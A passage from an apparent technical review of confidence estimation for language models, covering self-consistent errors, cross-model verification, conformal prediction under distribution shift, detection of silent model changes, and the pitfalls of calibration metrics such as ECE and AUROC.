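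They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They also measured how concentrated its answers were:

Con = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities over the M options. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01, but its concentration is about 0.88. A confidence score would therefore reveal this error if it followed accuracy, but not if it followed concentration.

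Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Yax and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights and a linear probe on the hidden states to minimise the squared error of the predicted accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on the held-out topics, which looks like a success by the usual standards.

But whether the trained confidence tracked concentration or accuracy more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, even though the model's real accuracy was lower on many questions because it consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration.

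Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled the training problems, while the held-out medical and academic questions covered quite different topics from the training questions. They tested this by evaluating every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on both arithmetic datasets but concentration on the academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed concentration on every dataset.

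They also used embeddings to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. As this distance grew, confidence increasingly matched concentration instead of accuracy. The ability to follow concentration appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects, while the ability to follow accuracy appeared later and worked only near the training data.

If a model can't distinguish its firm true beliefs from its firm false ones, training should lead it to assign them all about the same probability of being right. For example, if 80% of its firm answers on a new subject are right, it minimises squared error by giving each a probability of about 0.8. On subjects close to its training data, it can do better by learning which topics it gets wrong, much as an outside observer could. Yax and colleagues suggest that confidently held errors may not be detectable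 from inside the model.

The probe had access to hidden states, so the result is evidence that such access would not solve the problem. However, Tan and colleagues' probes did better, perhaps because they used hidden states from after the model had answered and their training data included self-consistent errors. When these probes were trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse, their average AUROC on self-consistent errors was about 0.75, so internal signals carry some information about repeated errors even in subjects the probes weren't trained on. Yax and colleagues used small models and excluded written reasoning, so large reasoning models may behave differently.

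### Asking other models

The simplest source of outside evidence is another vendor's model. If that model always answers KRAS G12C and the pharmacist's model always answers KRAS G12D, at least one is wrong, so she knows to check.

Xue and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a target and a verifier. They drew ten answers from each model and computed two scores: the average disagreement among the target's answers (D_self), and the average disagreement between the target's answers and the verifier's (D_cross). They combined these as

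D = (1 − λ) · D_self + λ · D_cross

where λ is a weight chosen on labelled questions. This simple mix came close to the best performance they could get from a neural network trained on both sets of comparisons. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, adding the second model raised AUROC by an average of up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Even a verifier weaker than the target could help.

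To save money, they also tried calling the verifier only when agreement among the target's answers was neither very high nor very low. This kept 95% of the gain while cutting verifier calls by 13.5% to 28%. But the rule accepts any answer with very high agreement, so the pharmacist's five identical wrong answers would never reach the verifier. A user worried about repeated errors should instead check some of the unanimous answers.

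Hamidieh and colleagues at MIT designed their method for such cases. For each question, they compute the average similarity among the target's own answers (S_own) and the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models (S_cross). Their total score adds the target's own variation to a measure of disagreement between models:

(1 − S_own) + (S_own − S_cross) = 1 − S_cross

They call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic, although a model's own variation can also come from missing knowledge. In the pharmacist's case, S_own is 1, so the first term is 0. If S_cross is 0.3, the second term and the total are both 0.7. S_own cancels out when the two terms are added, so the total score is the average disagreement with the group.

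They tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. Taking two answers from each of the five models gave higher AUROCs on average than taking ten from the target model, so the gain didn't require more samples. The gain in AUROC was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, wrong answers still had significantly more disagreement between models than right ones.

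The method also helped with two commercial models on SimpleQA, where variation among each model's own answers was a poor predictor of its errors. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Mistral 7B as the target, the average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of several other methods, including one that combined self-consistency and stated confidence.

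The practical benefit was smaller than these gains suggest. When the system rejected the most uncertain 20% of HotpotQA answers, accuracy among the rest was 69.2% with the total score and 66.2% with the target's own variation. The method also worked poorly on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarization, because disagreement between models did not indicate error there.

*CoE* (2026) cites Kruse and colleagues (2025), whose method is known as MUSE, for measuring disagreement between models with Jensen–Shannon divergence. *CUSP* (2026) gives the formula for K models. If pₖ is the share of model k's answers that fall into each meaning group, and p̄ is the average of these shares over the models, then

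D_JS = H(p̄) − (1 / K) · Σₖ H(pₖ)

If two models each repeat a single answer, and the two answers differ, D_JS is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both models always give the same wrong answer, D_JS is 0. The formula has the same structure as the one for ambiguity, but it compares models instead of clarifications.

A second model can also judge the target's answer instead of producing its own. Tan and colleagues gave the target's answers to an open-weight verifier and trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states. This requires labelled answers but only text from the target, so it works on closed models. In detecting Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own.

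### When models share errors

A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. The chance that model B repeats one of model A's errors is

P(B wrong | A wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Studies of correlated errors often report only how often models give the same wrong answer when they are both wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But if model B is wrong on 40% of the questions that model A gets wrong, B repeats only 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%, of A's errors. The other 65% would still show up as disagreement.

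The same study found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that users can't rely on consensus to improve reliability. This is strong evidence against choosing answers by majority vote, though the vote included weaker models, and a user needs labelled questions to know which model is best.

Disagreement may still be useful as a warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on 1.6%. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so at least one other model had the right answer for about 83% of its mistakes. But at least one would probably also disagree with many of its right answers, and the user would have to check those as well.

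*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 349 models on one leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 in a test on résumés. Models from the same developer or with similar designs tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

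Some errors are common to nearly every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on free-text questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. The overlap between models is probably higher in general, because Llama was the larger model and the count excluded errors that it made only some of the time. Free text also allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test, so two wrong models are less likely to agree. Free-text questions are therefore closer to the pharmacist's case, but the findings on accurate models suggest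 that two current flagship models could share more errors.

Hamidieh and colleagues found only a small gain on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They attribute the gain's small size to the variety of acceptable answers. Another possible explanation is that the models made the same errors because they had learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

### A test on unanimous answers

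Most studies mix unanimous answers with varied ones, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether a method can detect repeated errors. A better test would use only unanimous answers. Researchers would ask each of several flagship models from different vendors at least 2,000 clear free-text questions with verified answers. They would draw 20 answers to each question and keep only the questions on which all 20 agreed. In the study of diffusion models, wrong unanimous answers made up about 5% of the sample. At that rate, 2,000 questions would give around 100 such errors per model.

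On these answers, self-consistency and semantic entropy can't distinguish right from wrong. The researchers would compare the AUROCs of four other signals: the model's stated confidence, its agreement across reworded questions, an external calibrator that reads the question and answer, and agreement with another vendor's model. They would train the calibrator on subjects that aren't in the test, since Yax and colleagues' results suggest that it could otherwise succeed by learning which topics the model gets wrong. They would also report how often the other vendor's model made the same errors.

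If stated confidence or rewording did well, a single model's outputs would be enough to reveal many of the errors it repeats. If only the second model did well, the pharmacist should send her second request to another vendor's model instead of asking the first one again. She would still need a source such as a drug reference database to catch errors that both models repeat.

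## Does an estimate stay valid when the questions or the model change?

Suppose the pharmacist looks up 100 answers in March and fits a recalibration curve to them. In June her hospital opens a cancer ward, and in August the vendor updates the model. The curve is now out of date because it was fitted to the questions and model from March. A conformal threshold goes out of date in the same way, because its guarantee requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the labelled ones.

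Some researchers prefer signals from the model itself, such as token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers. They argue that these should carry over to new subjects because nobody fitted them to the old ones. Defenders of fitted methods reply that the same raw score can also correspond to different accuracy on different questions. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.176 on the exam questions that Tao and colleagues used, but 0.325 in Mbacke and colleagues' test on SimpleQA.

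Whether an estimate stays valid depends on what has changed. The share of hard questions may rise, the questions may cover new subjects, or the vendor may replace the model without changing its name.

### A larger share of hard questions

Suppose that in March 70% of the model's answers were right, including 80% of those with a score of 0.80. The hospital then prints a leaflet that covers the easy questions, and the model gets only 40% of the remaining questions right. Suppose also that the spread of scores is unchanged among right answers and among wrong answers.

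A score of 0.80 meant odds of 4 to 1 that the answer was right. The odds for all answers together were 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, so seeing this score multiplied the odds by 4 / 2.33 ≈ 1.71. The overall odds are now 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and 0.67 × 1.71 ≈ 1.14. Converted back to a probability, this is 1.14 / 2.14, or about 0.53. In general, if a is the old accuracy, a′ the new one and c the old score, the corrected score c′ satisfies

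c′ / (1 − c′) = [c / (1 − c)] · [a′ / (1 − a′)] / [a / (1 − a)]

In this example the correction divides all the odds by 3.5. The pharmacist's threshold of 0.8 now corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.93. If she keeps accepting answers with an uncorrected score of 0.80, nearly half of the answers with that score will be wrong. The AUROC doesn't change, because the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are each distributed as before. This helps explain why rankings often remain reliable after a change that makes the probabilities inaccurate.

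The correction requires only the new accuracy, which she can estimate by labelling a random sample of recent answers. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 35% or 45% instead of 40%, the old 0.80 would become 0.48 or 0.58, respectively.

She can't infer the new accuracy from unlabelled scores alone. Suppose 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones used to score above 0.75, so that 65% of all answers did, and now only 50% do. If right and wrong answers each kept their spread of scores, the new accuracy a′ must satisfy 0.8a′ + 0.3(1 − a′) = 0.5, which gives 40%. But if the scores already reflect how hard each question is, answers with a given score may instead be right as often as before. In that case about 86% of the answers above 0.75 would still be right, along with 40% of the rest, and the overall accuracy would be 63%. The unlabelled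 scores fit both explanations equally well. A few dozen labels on answers above 0.75 would help her choose between them, since 64% of those answers would be right in the first case and 86% in the second.

### New subjects

The 2025 study *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* measured how much worse a fitted estimator performs on an unfamiliar dataset. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using six datasets, three multiple-choice and three short-answer, that tested factual knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. The AUROC averaged 0.79 on new questions from the dataset a probe was trained on, and 0.63 on another dataset with the same answer format.

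They then added four or five inputs that mean the same thing on any dataset, which they call data-agnostic features. For multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy of those probabilities. For short answers, they were the average and maximum, across the answer's tokens, of the token's negative log-probability and of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

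With these inputs, the average AUROC on other datasets rose to 0.66, which recovers about a fifth of the loss. The benefit varied greatly. A Llama 2 probe trained on SQuAD, a reading test, improved from 0.669 to 0.782 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.796 of a probe trained on TriviaQA itself. Llama 2 probes trained on RACE, another reading test, and tested on SWAG, a test of common sense, stayed near chance with or without the new inputs, as did those trained on SWAG and tested on RACE. Each probe already had 4,096 inputs from the hidden states, and some probes gave the new ones little weight, most clearly the Llama 2 probe trained on SWAG.

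The new inputs mostly worsened calibration. ECE rose in 30 of the 36 transfers, a count that includes probes trained on two datasets at once. The increases are weak evidence of harm in some cases, since some of the original probes had a low ECE only because their scores barely varied. One trained on MMLU and tested on SWAG had an ECE of 0.013 but an AUROC of only 0.547.

The results partly support those who prefer the model's own signals, since token probabilities helped the probes on most new datasets. But the researchers didn't test the probabilities without the hidden states, so the study can't show that they generalize better on their own. Black-box users can't see token probabilities or hidden states. They could give an external calibrator stated confidence and agreement as inputs, but these results don't show whether that would help it on new subjects. The closest black-box evidence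 is Pinocchio, whose ranking carried over well to new models, although correcting its probabilities took about 100 labels.

### Reweighting the labelled questions

A user who has questions from a new subject but no answers to them can still adjust a conformal threshold. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. They convert all the questions to embeddings and train a classifier to tell the old questions from the new. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that a question x is new, the weight of a labelled question is

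w(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] · (n_old / n_new)

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of old and new questions. The threshold is then the lowest score that leaves no more than 10% of the total weight above it. The total includes one extra weight, as large as the largest of the others, that always counts as above the threshold. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

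Suppose nine of the pharmacist's 99 labelled questions concern cancer drugs, but half of her new questions do. Each labelled cancer question should then get a weight of 0.5 / (9/99) = 5.5, and each of the others 0.55. A new cancer question adds its own weight of 5.5, which brings the total to 104.5, and at most 10% of that, or 10.45, can lie above the threshold. The new question's weight counts towards this limit, so even one labelled cancer question above the threshold would bring the weight there to 11, which exceeds the limit. The threshold therefore can't be lower than the highest score among the nine cancer questions, and one unusually hard question could make every set large. By the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw², the effective sample size of her 99 labelled questions is now about 33.

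Lin and colleagues tested the method on 16 open-weight models and 17 subjects from MMLU, calibrating on one subject and testing on another in all 272 combinations. For every model, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target on some combinations, and for several models it fell short on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where coverage had been lowest. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

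This correction requires information about what the new questions look like, and it assumes that the model is about as accurate on them as on similar old ones. Questions about a drug approved after the model's training ended may look just like questions about older drugs, so the weights wouldn't reflect the model's lower accuracy on them. The proof therefore guarantees only 90% minus a gap, which depends on how differently the scores behave on old and new questions. Users can't measure that gap without labels. The experiments used the model's probabilities for six answer options, so they don't show how well weighting works on free text or with sampled answers.

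If the subjects are the same and only their proportions have changed, the user needs to know which group each question belongs to. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) estimates the group with a classifier, and its guarantees hold only if the classifier's probabilities meet a fairly strict standard of accuracy. In a test on detecting hallucinations, the standard and adaptive methods both came close to the target on average, but the standard method's results varied more across mixes of questions. When the mix has hardly changed, the adaptive method can be more conservative than necessary.

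### A different model behind the same name

Vendors sometimes announce that a model name now points to something else. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6. It recommends other models for production use. Choosing a more specific name reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In March OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and said the fix might improve some results. Developers using that model got the fix without changing anything. Google went further and redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model.

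In February OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. But the same weights can produce different probabilities if a vendor changes the settings it runs them with. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect of two such settings, temperature and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They ran eight small models in twelve configurations, combining four temperatures with three levels of precision.

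The table shows average coverage over the eight models when they ran at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit weights. The target was 90%. DBpedia-14 tests how well a model sorts texts into 14 categories.

| Dataset | Calibrated on the same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
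| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

The questions and the trained model were the same throughout. The earlier example of two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 shows that temperature alone can have this effect. If the less likely answer is the right one, its nonconformity score is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.85 includes it in the set. At temperature 0.5 its score rises to 0.94, so the same threshold excludes it. A threshold fitted to shares of sampled answers could fail in the same way.

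These averages are weaker evidence about quantization, because nine of the eleven other configurations differ from the deployed one in temperature and only two differ in precision alone. The size of the loss also varied widely between models and datasets, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting it.

Their most direct correction is to calibrate separately on every configuration and use the highest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets. Pooling the labelled answers from all the configurations still left average coverage at only 0.686 on MMLU-Pro. To use the highest threshold, a user must know every configuration the vendor might choose and be able to run the labelled questions on each. The pharmacist can't do this, though a company that hosts an open-weight model can.

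### Testing whether the model has changed

Interfaces can change without notice to users, a problem for which *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test that uses only text. The user chooses about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten responses to each from the interface and from a reference source. The reference can be the published weights if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model it has to be responses the user saved earlier from the same interface.

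The test compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, position by position, and counts matching tokens or characters. If k is the share of positions that match, the statistic is

D = k(reference, reference) + k(new, new) − 2 · k(reference, new)

where each term is an average over pairs. Suppose two reference responses match in 60% of positions on average, as do two new ones, but a reference response and a new one match in only 48%. Then D = 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.96 = 0.24. If both batches came from the same model, D would be close to 0. To judge whether 0.24 is large, the user shuffles the responses between the two batches many times and recomputes D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high, the test reports a change.

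That 5% is the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the test's power is the chance of detecting a real change. In simulations with Llama and Mistral models, the median power was 77.4% against a range of changes that included quantization and watermarking, which alters word choices so the vendor can later recognise its own text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave responses that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than $1.

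*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that on smaller models the test's power against quantization was always below 20% and usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. A vendor could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The study also found large differences between copies of the same model run on different software, so a positive result doesn't prove that a vendor has substituted another model. This is less of a problem for the pharmacist, who only wants to know whether the responses have changed. She can check the false-alarm rate by comparing two batches from the same afternoon.

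A positive result also doesn't show that her confidence scores have become wrong. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39) between the distance separating two versions of a model and the difference in their accuracy. The test is best used as an inexpensive way to decide when to check the labelled answers.

### Answers that change from day to day

Random sampling can make a model answer the same question differently from one day to the next, even if the model hasn't been updated. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 claims was true. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. For such a claim, two answers from an unchanged model would disagree about half the time.

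In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a longer experiment, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Fact checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which they defined as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were accurate, and the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases.

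TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several correctly answered 2025 (the women's European title) on some days but 2022 on others. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

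The experiment measured the reliability of whole products, including any search tools they use, which is what matters to most users, but it can't show why an answer changed. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing the articles, so new search results can change an answer even if the model stays the same. Asking each question several times a day would help separate random variation from lasting change.

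The "confidence problem" in the October report's subtitle is about tone. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said chatbots give answers in the same confident tone whether the answers are right or out of date. The five criteria cover whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, not whether a numerical confidence matches its accuracy, so the report isn't evidence about calibration.

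### Monitoring with labelled answers

The pharmacist can check calibration directly by rerunning a fixed set of questions with known answers every month, or whenever a cheaper test suggests a change. She groups the new answers by confidence score and compares each group's accuracy with its accuracy in March. She needs this comparison as well as the overall accuracy because a fall among high-scoring answers, which she accepts unchecked, could be offset by a rise among low-scoring ones.

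Suppose 90% of answers in the top band used to be right, and she wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of labelled answers she needs in that band is

n = [(1.96 · √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 · √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall to 70% would take 24 answers, while detecting a fall to 85% would take 316.

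The 86 answers are enough only if the original 90% is exact. If she estimated it from a batch of the same size, she would need about 199 answers in each batch. Watching five bands also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Testing each band at the 1% significance level brings this back below 5%, but raises the requirement from 86 answers per band to 124.

If a fifth of the model's answers fall in the top band, getting 86 of them takes about 430 questions, and looking up the correct answers at $20 each would cost $8,600. She pays this only once, because the correct answers stay the same when she reruns the questions, except that she has to update the answer key when facts change, such as the name of the prime minister or the recommended dose of a drug.

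A fixed set of questions can reveal a change in the model, but to detect a change in the questions being asked, she also needs to label a random sample of recent ones. If accuracy within the bands stays steady on the fixed set but falls on the recent sample, the new questions are the likely cause, and she should collect more labels from the cancer ward. If it falls on both, the model has probably changed, and she should check every answer until she has refitted her scores to the new model's answers.

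## Do the standard scores measure trustworthiness?

Researchers usually judge a confidence method by a single score, and the choice of score can change which method looks best. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, SteerConf had the highest mean AUROC, but the averaged full-distribution prompt had about half SteerConf's ECE. Pinocchio ranks answers far better than Platt-scaled stated confidence but has a worse ECE. Some of the disagreement among the five views is therefore about how to measure performance.

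### How the bins change the ECE

A single answer is either right or wrong, so its score can't be compared with an accuracy. The ECE therefore groups answers with similar scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy, but errors within a bin can cancel out. For example, a bin might contain 50 answers scored 0.82, of which 46 are right, and 50 scored 0.88, of which 39 are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though both scores are off by 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns about opposite errors of this kind.

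*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) measured how much the choice of bins changes the ECE of stated confidence. GPT-5.2 answered 1,000 MMLU questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. For the same answers and confidence scores, the ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 bins that each held the same number of answers.

GPT-5.2 used only 23 different numbers on these questions, and the three most common made up 83% of its responses, so moving a bin boundary slightly can move hundreds of answers to a different bin. The exact figures are uncertain, since another of Dai and Wang's tables gives 0.07 for the first ECE, but the explanation is sound. When a model uses so few numbers, a researcher can avoid the problem by giving each number its own bin.

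### Gaps that come from chance

The ECE is also too high in small samples. If a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 300 fair coin tosses, her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if we divide the tosses into 15 random groups of 20, few groups will contain exactly ten heads. The share of heads in a group will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. The ECE averages the absolute size of these gaps, so groups above and below 0.5 don't cancel out, and her ECE will be about 0.09 instead of zero.

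A real ECE would put all 300 forecasts in one bin, because they have the same score, and the average gap from chance would be only about 0.02. But a language model's scores may be spread over many bins. If a bin has nₖ answers and its average score equals its true accuracy aₖ, the expected gap from chance is roughly

0.8 · √(aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ)

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, chance creates a gap between its confidence and its observed accuracy, which biases the expected calibration error (ECE) upward. For 20 answers, the gap averages 0.09 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.04 at 95%. Four times as many answers would halve it. When a confidence score is badly wrong, chance makes the gap smaller about as often as it makes it larger, so the bias mostly disappears. The ECE is therefore least reliable for well-calibrated models.

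Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, confirmed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 answers and 15 bins, the ECE was consistently well above zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the size of the bias can differ between models, so it may not cancel out when they are compared.

The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. When Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, they chose the best method for only three classifiers. They chose the best method for seven when they used their own estimator, which uses the largest number of equal-sized bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. These counts are approximate because they estimated which method was best from fitted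 curves.

The same caution applies to very low ECEs for language models. GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.0104 on 500 CoQA questions, 95.6% of which it answered correctly. With the same accuracy and number of questions, even a perfectly calibrated model whose scores all fell in one bin would have an ECE of about 0.007 on average, by chance alone.

### Correcting for chance

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* describes an estimator that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each squared gap:

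D = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · [(confₖ − accₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ) / (nₖ − 1)]

Suppose one of the forecaster's groups has 12 heads in 20 tosses. The gap is 0.1 and its square is 0.010. The correction is 0.6 × 0.4 / 19, or about 0.013, so the group contributes −0.003. Other groups contribute positive amounts, and the expected total is zero, as it should be for a calibrated forecaster. D is in squared units, so a constant gap of 0.1 gives a D of 0.01.

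This estimator still uses bins, so opposite errors can still cancel within one. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a measure without bins, called rankECE. They sort the answers by score and multiply the error of each answer by the error of the next:

R = (1 / n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

If the scores are calibrated, one answer's error is unrelated to its neighbour's, and the products of neighbouring errors average to zero. If every score is 0.2 too high, the products average about 0.04, the square of 0.2. The expected value of R is never above the true squared error, but it can be too low if the scores switch rapidly between too high and too low. Using R as an estimate therefore means assuming that they don't. Chatterjee and Barber show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one, no estimator of calibration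 error is reliable for every possible model, however many answers a researcher labels.

Another solution is to replace the bins with weights that shrink gradually as scores get further apart. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses one such measure, SmoothECE, so an answer's contribution doesn't depend on which side of a bin boundary it falls on. It sets the smoothing width to 0.05 to keep its results comparable with earlier ECE values.

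### Splitting the Brier score

Researchers can split the Brier score into parts that show calibration and discrimination separately. If each group k contains all the answers with the same score cₖ, and p̄ is the overall accuracy, then

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(cₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / n)(accₖ − p̄)² + p̄(1 − p̄)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and more of it lowers the Brier score. The last term depends only on the overall accuracy. In the pharmacist's ten-question example, where six answers were right, it is 0.24 for all three scores:

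| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for five | 0.045 | 0 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 if correct, 0.1 if incorrect | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0.388 |

The split shows that the third score's only fault is its calibration error, which recalibration can remove.

The last term makes it misleading to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. If every answer is given a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, the Brier score is 0.25 when half of the answers are right, but 0.0475 when 95% are. The Brier skill score, which Klassert used for his probes, removes most of this difference.

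### Comparing scores on different scales

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare stated confidence with semantic entropy without converting either to a probability, but it doesn't help a user choose a threshold. A score could have an AUROC of 0.9 even if every value fell between 0.97 and 0.99, and the pharmacist would then accept every answer.

ECEs are harder to compare because scores from semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and the degree measure must first be converted to probabilities. According to Wang and Zhang, SPUQ, like stated confidence, gives a score from 0 to 1 directly.

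How a score is converted to a confidence can affect ECE more than the method that produced the score. When five answers split by meaning into groups of three, one and one, semantic entropy is 0.95 nats. Dividing by the maximum of 1.61 and subtracting from one gives a confidence of 0.41. If 70% of such answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.29. A curve fitted to labelled answers would assign them a confidence of about 0.70, leaving almost no gap. Both conversions start from the same semantic entropy, so the difference in ECE comes entirely from the conversion.

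A fair comparison would fit the same kind of curve for every method, including stated confidence, on the same labelled answers and then test each method on new ones. Researchers should also report the raw ECE for methods that already give probabilities, since some users have no labels to fit a curve with.

### Calibrated overall but wrong in every group

Suppose the pharmacist's model gives a confidence of 0.85 to 100 answers about common drugs and 100 about rare ones. It gets 95% of the first group right and 75% of the second. Overall, 85% are right, so the ECE is 0, but the confidence is off by 0.10 in each group. Because 0.85 is above her threshold of 0.8, she accepts all the answers. Accepting an answer about a rare drug has an expected cost of $25, while checking it would cost $20.

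In a similar case from Dai and Wang's results, when GPT-5.2 stated its most common confidence, 95%, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU but 81% on TruthfulQA. A recalibration curve fitted to both datasets together would change 95% to about 85%, which is correct on average but too low for MMLU and too high for TruthfulQA.

A score that is calibrated within every group is also calibrated overall, so checking calibration within each group is the stricter test. But each group needs enough labeled answers. With only 20, a gap of 0.09 may be due to chance.

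### Errors in the correctness labels

Most studies use a program or another language model to decide which answers are right, and these judges make mistakes. If a judge mislabels a share e of answers in either direction, a band of answers with true accuracy a appears to have accuracy

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the judge mislabels 5% of answers (e = 5%), a band that is really 95% correct appears to be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% correct. Half of its apparent errors are right answers that the judge marked wrong. A band that is 5% correct appears to be 9.5% correct, and a band at 50% doesn't change. A perfectly calibrated score therefore looks overconfident at the top and underconfident at the bottom. Researchers who know e can reverse the calculation: (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.95. To find e, they have to check a sample of the labels by hand.

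Label errors also affect AUROC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect of errors that are unrelated to the confidence score. Their formula simplifies to

AUROC_observed = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5)(r + w − 1)

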